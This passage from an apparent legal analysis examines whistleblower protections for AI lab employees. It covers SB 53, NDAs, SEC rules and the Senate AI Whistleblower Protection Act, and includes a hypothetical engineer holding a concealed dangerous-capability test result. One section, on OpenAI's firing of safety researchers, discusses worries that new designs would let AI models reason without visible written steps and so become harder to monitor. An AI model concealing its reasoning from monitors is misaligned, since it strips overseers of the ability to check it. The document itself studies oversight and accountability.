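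The political history of SB 53 may explain why California drew the class so narrowly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to support innovation while adding basic safeguards. Governor Newsom had vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. LawAI thought an earlier draft of SB 53 was clearly meant to minimise controversy. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments then narrowed eligibility further.

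A better reason for caution is that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. LawAI also warns that publishing details about dangerous capabilities could help someone reproduce them. Those are good reasons to limit who may receive the information, but they don't explain why a safety researcher should have more protection than a product engineer who gives the same file to the attorney general.

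SB 53's narrow class of protected employees matters less than the critics suggest if the developer has made a misleading statement, because any employee can then use section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves in force. If the developer has said nothing, the restriction matters a great deal.

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for reports that accuse them. If directors received a report in March about the 31% run and the company repeated its safety claim in June, it would struggle to argue in a later case that it had acted in good faith.

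### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

An employee may keep quiet because of an agreement she signed, even if the law protects her. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that more than 500 people may have signed.

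Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign the non-disparagement clause in its exit agreement, putting at risk shares worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would let former employees keep their shares, removed the clause from its standard exit agreement, and released most former staff from it. Anthropic also dropped similar terms from its severance agreements.

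That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. An SEC rule bars anyone from impeding reports of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC hasn't publicly announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

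The SEC enforces the rule fairly strictly. In 2015, the contractor KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval, though the SEC didn't claim that this had stopped anyone from reporting. In 2023, the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up their whistleblower awards, so being private didn't exempt OpenAI from the rule. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it wouldn't stop a company from enforcing its agreement against an employee who told a newspaper.

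A developer could also claim that its test methods and scores are trade secrets. A federal law from 2016 gives immunity from lawsuits and criminal charges to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Like section 1102.5, this immunity doesn't cover an employee who reports a dangerous but legal omission, because the employee isn't reporting a suspected violation.

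Many developers have policies on raising concerns. According to AIWI, a January 2026 safety index gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that its confidentiality agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero. AIWI also notes that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary, so an employee might not be able to enforce it.

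### Copying the evidence

A test log is much more persuasive than an employee's memory of it, but courts are wary of employees who take files with them. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a division of General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of company data, including trade secrets and confidential legal advice, after learning that her job was ending. She then brought a qui tam suit, and the company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement and won.

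The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld that result in 2011. It left open whether public policy might excuse a relator who takes documents, but said she would have to show that taking them was reasonably necessary for her case. Cafasso's "vast and indiscriminate" copying clearly wasn't.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied files and reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators. The bank sued him, and in 2017 a judge refused to throw out his defence that whistleblower law excused his actions. In 2022, a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation.

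An engineer with the 31% result should therefore probably take only the log of that run, the message explaining why the card omits the result, and a note of where the other records are. An investigator who knows the run's date and file name can demand the rest. She shouldn't open folders she has no permission to use, because the trade-secret immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access. She rarely needs to copy the test questions, which could be dangerous in the wrong hands, to show that the result exceeded 20%.

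### A regulator, a reporter or a researcher

American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to officials and managers. In 2007, two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect leaks to the press. The auditors had argued that a newspaper article could lead Congress to act, but the court held that the law protects only disclosures to the recipients it lists.

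The public therefore has to rely on the least protected route, disclosure to the press. An employee's report to California's attorney general is exempt from public-records requests, while a reporter could publish the 31% score the next day. The public learned from a *New York Times* article, rather than from a regulator, of allegations that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model tests (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

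The EU Directive protects an employee who goes public after an authority has failed to act within three months, or six in some cases. She can also go straight to the public if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little. This seems a better rule than the American one, because it gives officials the first chance to act but still lets her go public if they don't.

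Former employees can speak more freely if they stick to opinions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A former employee's view of a company's attitude isn't a trade secret. But readers can't learn from it what a particular test found, and a former employee who published the score could still be sued.

No US law in the table lists outside researchers as recipients, even though they may understand a test log better than any official. An employee who contacts one has to rely on the company's permission, and the employee and the company may later disagree about what that permission covered.

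### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, the engineer who sued xAI in June 2026, says he raised his safety concerns inside the company. One of his complaints is that his supervisor ignored Elon Musk's instructions to test properly.

Disobeying Musk isn't illegal, so this allegation alone wouldn't make Kim's complaints a report of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. His case would be stronger if he had reason to think xAI had promised the missing tests in its published safety framework, because breaking that promise could violate SB 53. Sarbanes-Oxley probably wouldn't help him, because SpaceX hadn't listed its shares when he lost his job. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on his claims.

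### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible to people. Many models write out their steps before answering, and OpenAI's investigators used those written steps to reconstruct the Hugging Face breach. The three researchers worried that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

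Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, gives the fullest account. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

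Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, the nonprofit investigating the breach, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and found that some of the Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

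#### What each side says

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It says it hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and gave few specifics.

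The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one message by mistake and reported it. But OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang sued, a court could treat a changing explanation as evidence that the company was hiding its real reason.

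#### Would the law protect them?

The OpenAI safety researchers' contact with Greenblatt probably wasn't a protected disclosure, because he was neither an official nor their manager. Their warnings inside OpenAI are more likely to qualify. SB 53 may cover them as safety researchers, but they would still need reasonable cause to believe that the new designs posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A general worry that models might become harder to monitor might not meet that standard. Section 1102.5 wouldn't apply unless they had also suspected that OpenAI was breaking a law.

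If the researchers got past that step, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Proof that one of them had leaked secrets would probably be enough. The loss of the disappearing messages could hurt both sides, since they might have shown whether the researchers shared anything confidential.

None of the three appears to have sued. Their dispute is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would treat someone who reported a hidden test result, because it isn't about one. Still, Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. That fear seems reasonable given how little OpenAI has said about what the three did wrong.

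#### The House letter

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October about three fired safety researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November.

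The lawmakers also raised the earlier employee warnings about monitoring. They wrote that OpenAI had answered a previous letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the warnings. That omission might make the answer a half-truth, depending on what Casar had asked.

OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the October letter. Democrats were then in the minority in the House and couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. They won majorities in both chambers in November, so starting in January a committee could order OpenAI to produce the records of its investigation.

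### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in the US Senate would close much of the gap for dangerous but lawful conduct. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security failure that could let someone steal AI technology. An "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

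The employee would need only a reasonable belief that a danger exists, and the danger wouldn't have to be illegal or threaten any minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have long been protected under a similar standard. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss as permitted recipients. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that she would have six years to file a claim but receive no reward for reporting.

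The bill still wouldn't protect a disclosure to a journalist or an outside researcher. It would have covered Balesni's talks with the senior executive if he reasonably believed that the new designs posed a substantial and specific danger, but not his contact with Greenblatt.

The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

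In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote unless any senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and Grassley's may have been one of them.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill or the amendment before the new members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new majorities may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice.

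### An engineer with the 31% result

Suppose the engineer who ran the second test works in San Francisco for a large developer. The system card says, "Our testing shows that the model remains below our threshold," and her manager has told her to forget about the 31%. Her lawyer would probably consider the possible recipients in roughly this order:

1. The lawyer herself. The trade-secret immunity covers what the engineer tells an attorney in order to report a suspected violation, so she can explain the run before she decides anything else.
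2. The Justice Department, if the developer sells the model to federal agencies. A colleague could file a qui tam suit first, and news coverage could weaken hers, so this can't wait long.
3. The SEC, if investors may have relied on the claim. Dodd-Frank protects her only once she has reported.
4. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects this report whether or not she belongs to the safety staff.
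5. Her company's internal channel or a more senior manager.
6. A member of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley protects this if the developer is a listed company and she reasonably suspects fraud on shareholders. Otherwise her protection is uncertain.
7. A journalist or an outside researcher, who could do the most to inform the public but offers her the least protection.

The timing of the internal report is the hardest to decide. If she doesn't know why the second run scored higher, she should probably ask inside the company first, because a colleague may have found that the better tools leaked answers. The company could also correct the card within days, much sooner than any investigation would finish. But an internal report alerts the people who hid the result, and if they fire her before she contacts the SEC, Dodd-Frank won't protect her. A careful lawyer might send the SEC report and the internal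 one on the same day.

Her position is weaker if the card says only, "The model scored 12% with basic tools." She could still report a violation if the developer's framework required a published summary of the second run. Otherwise, she would have to rely on SB 53's protection for warnings about danger. The developer's own 20% threshold would help her show that her worry was reasonable.

If she is a product engineer whom SB 53 doesn't cover, and the developer never mentioned the test or promised to run it, none of the American laws in the table clearly protects her. She could sue for wrongful dismissal, arguing that firing her violated public policy. California courts allow such claims, but the policy must come from an existing law, and LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict how a court will rule.
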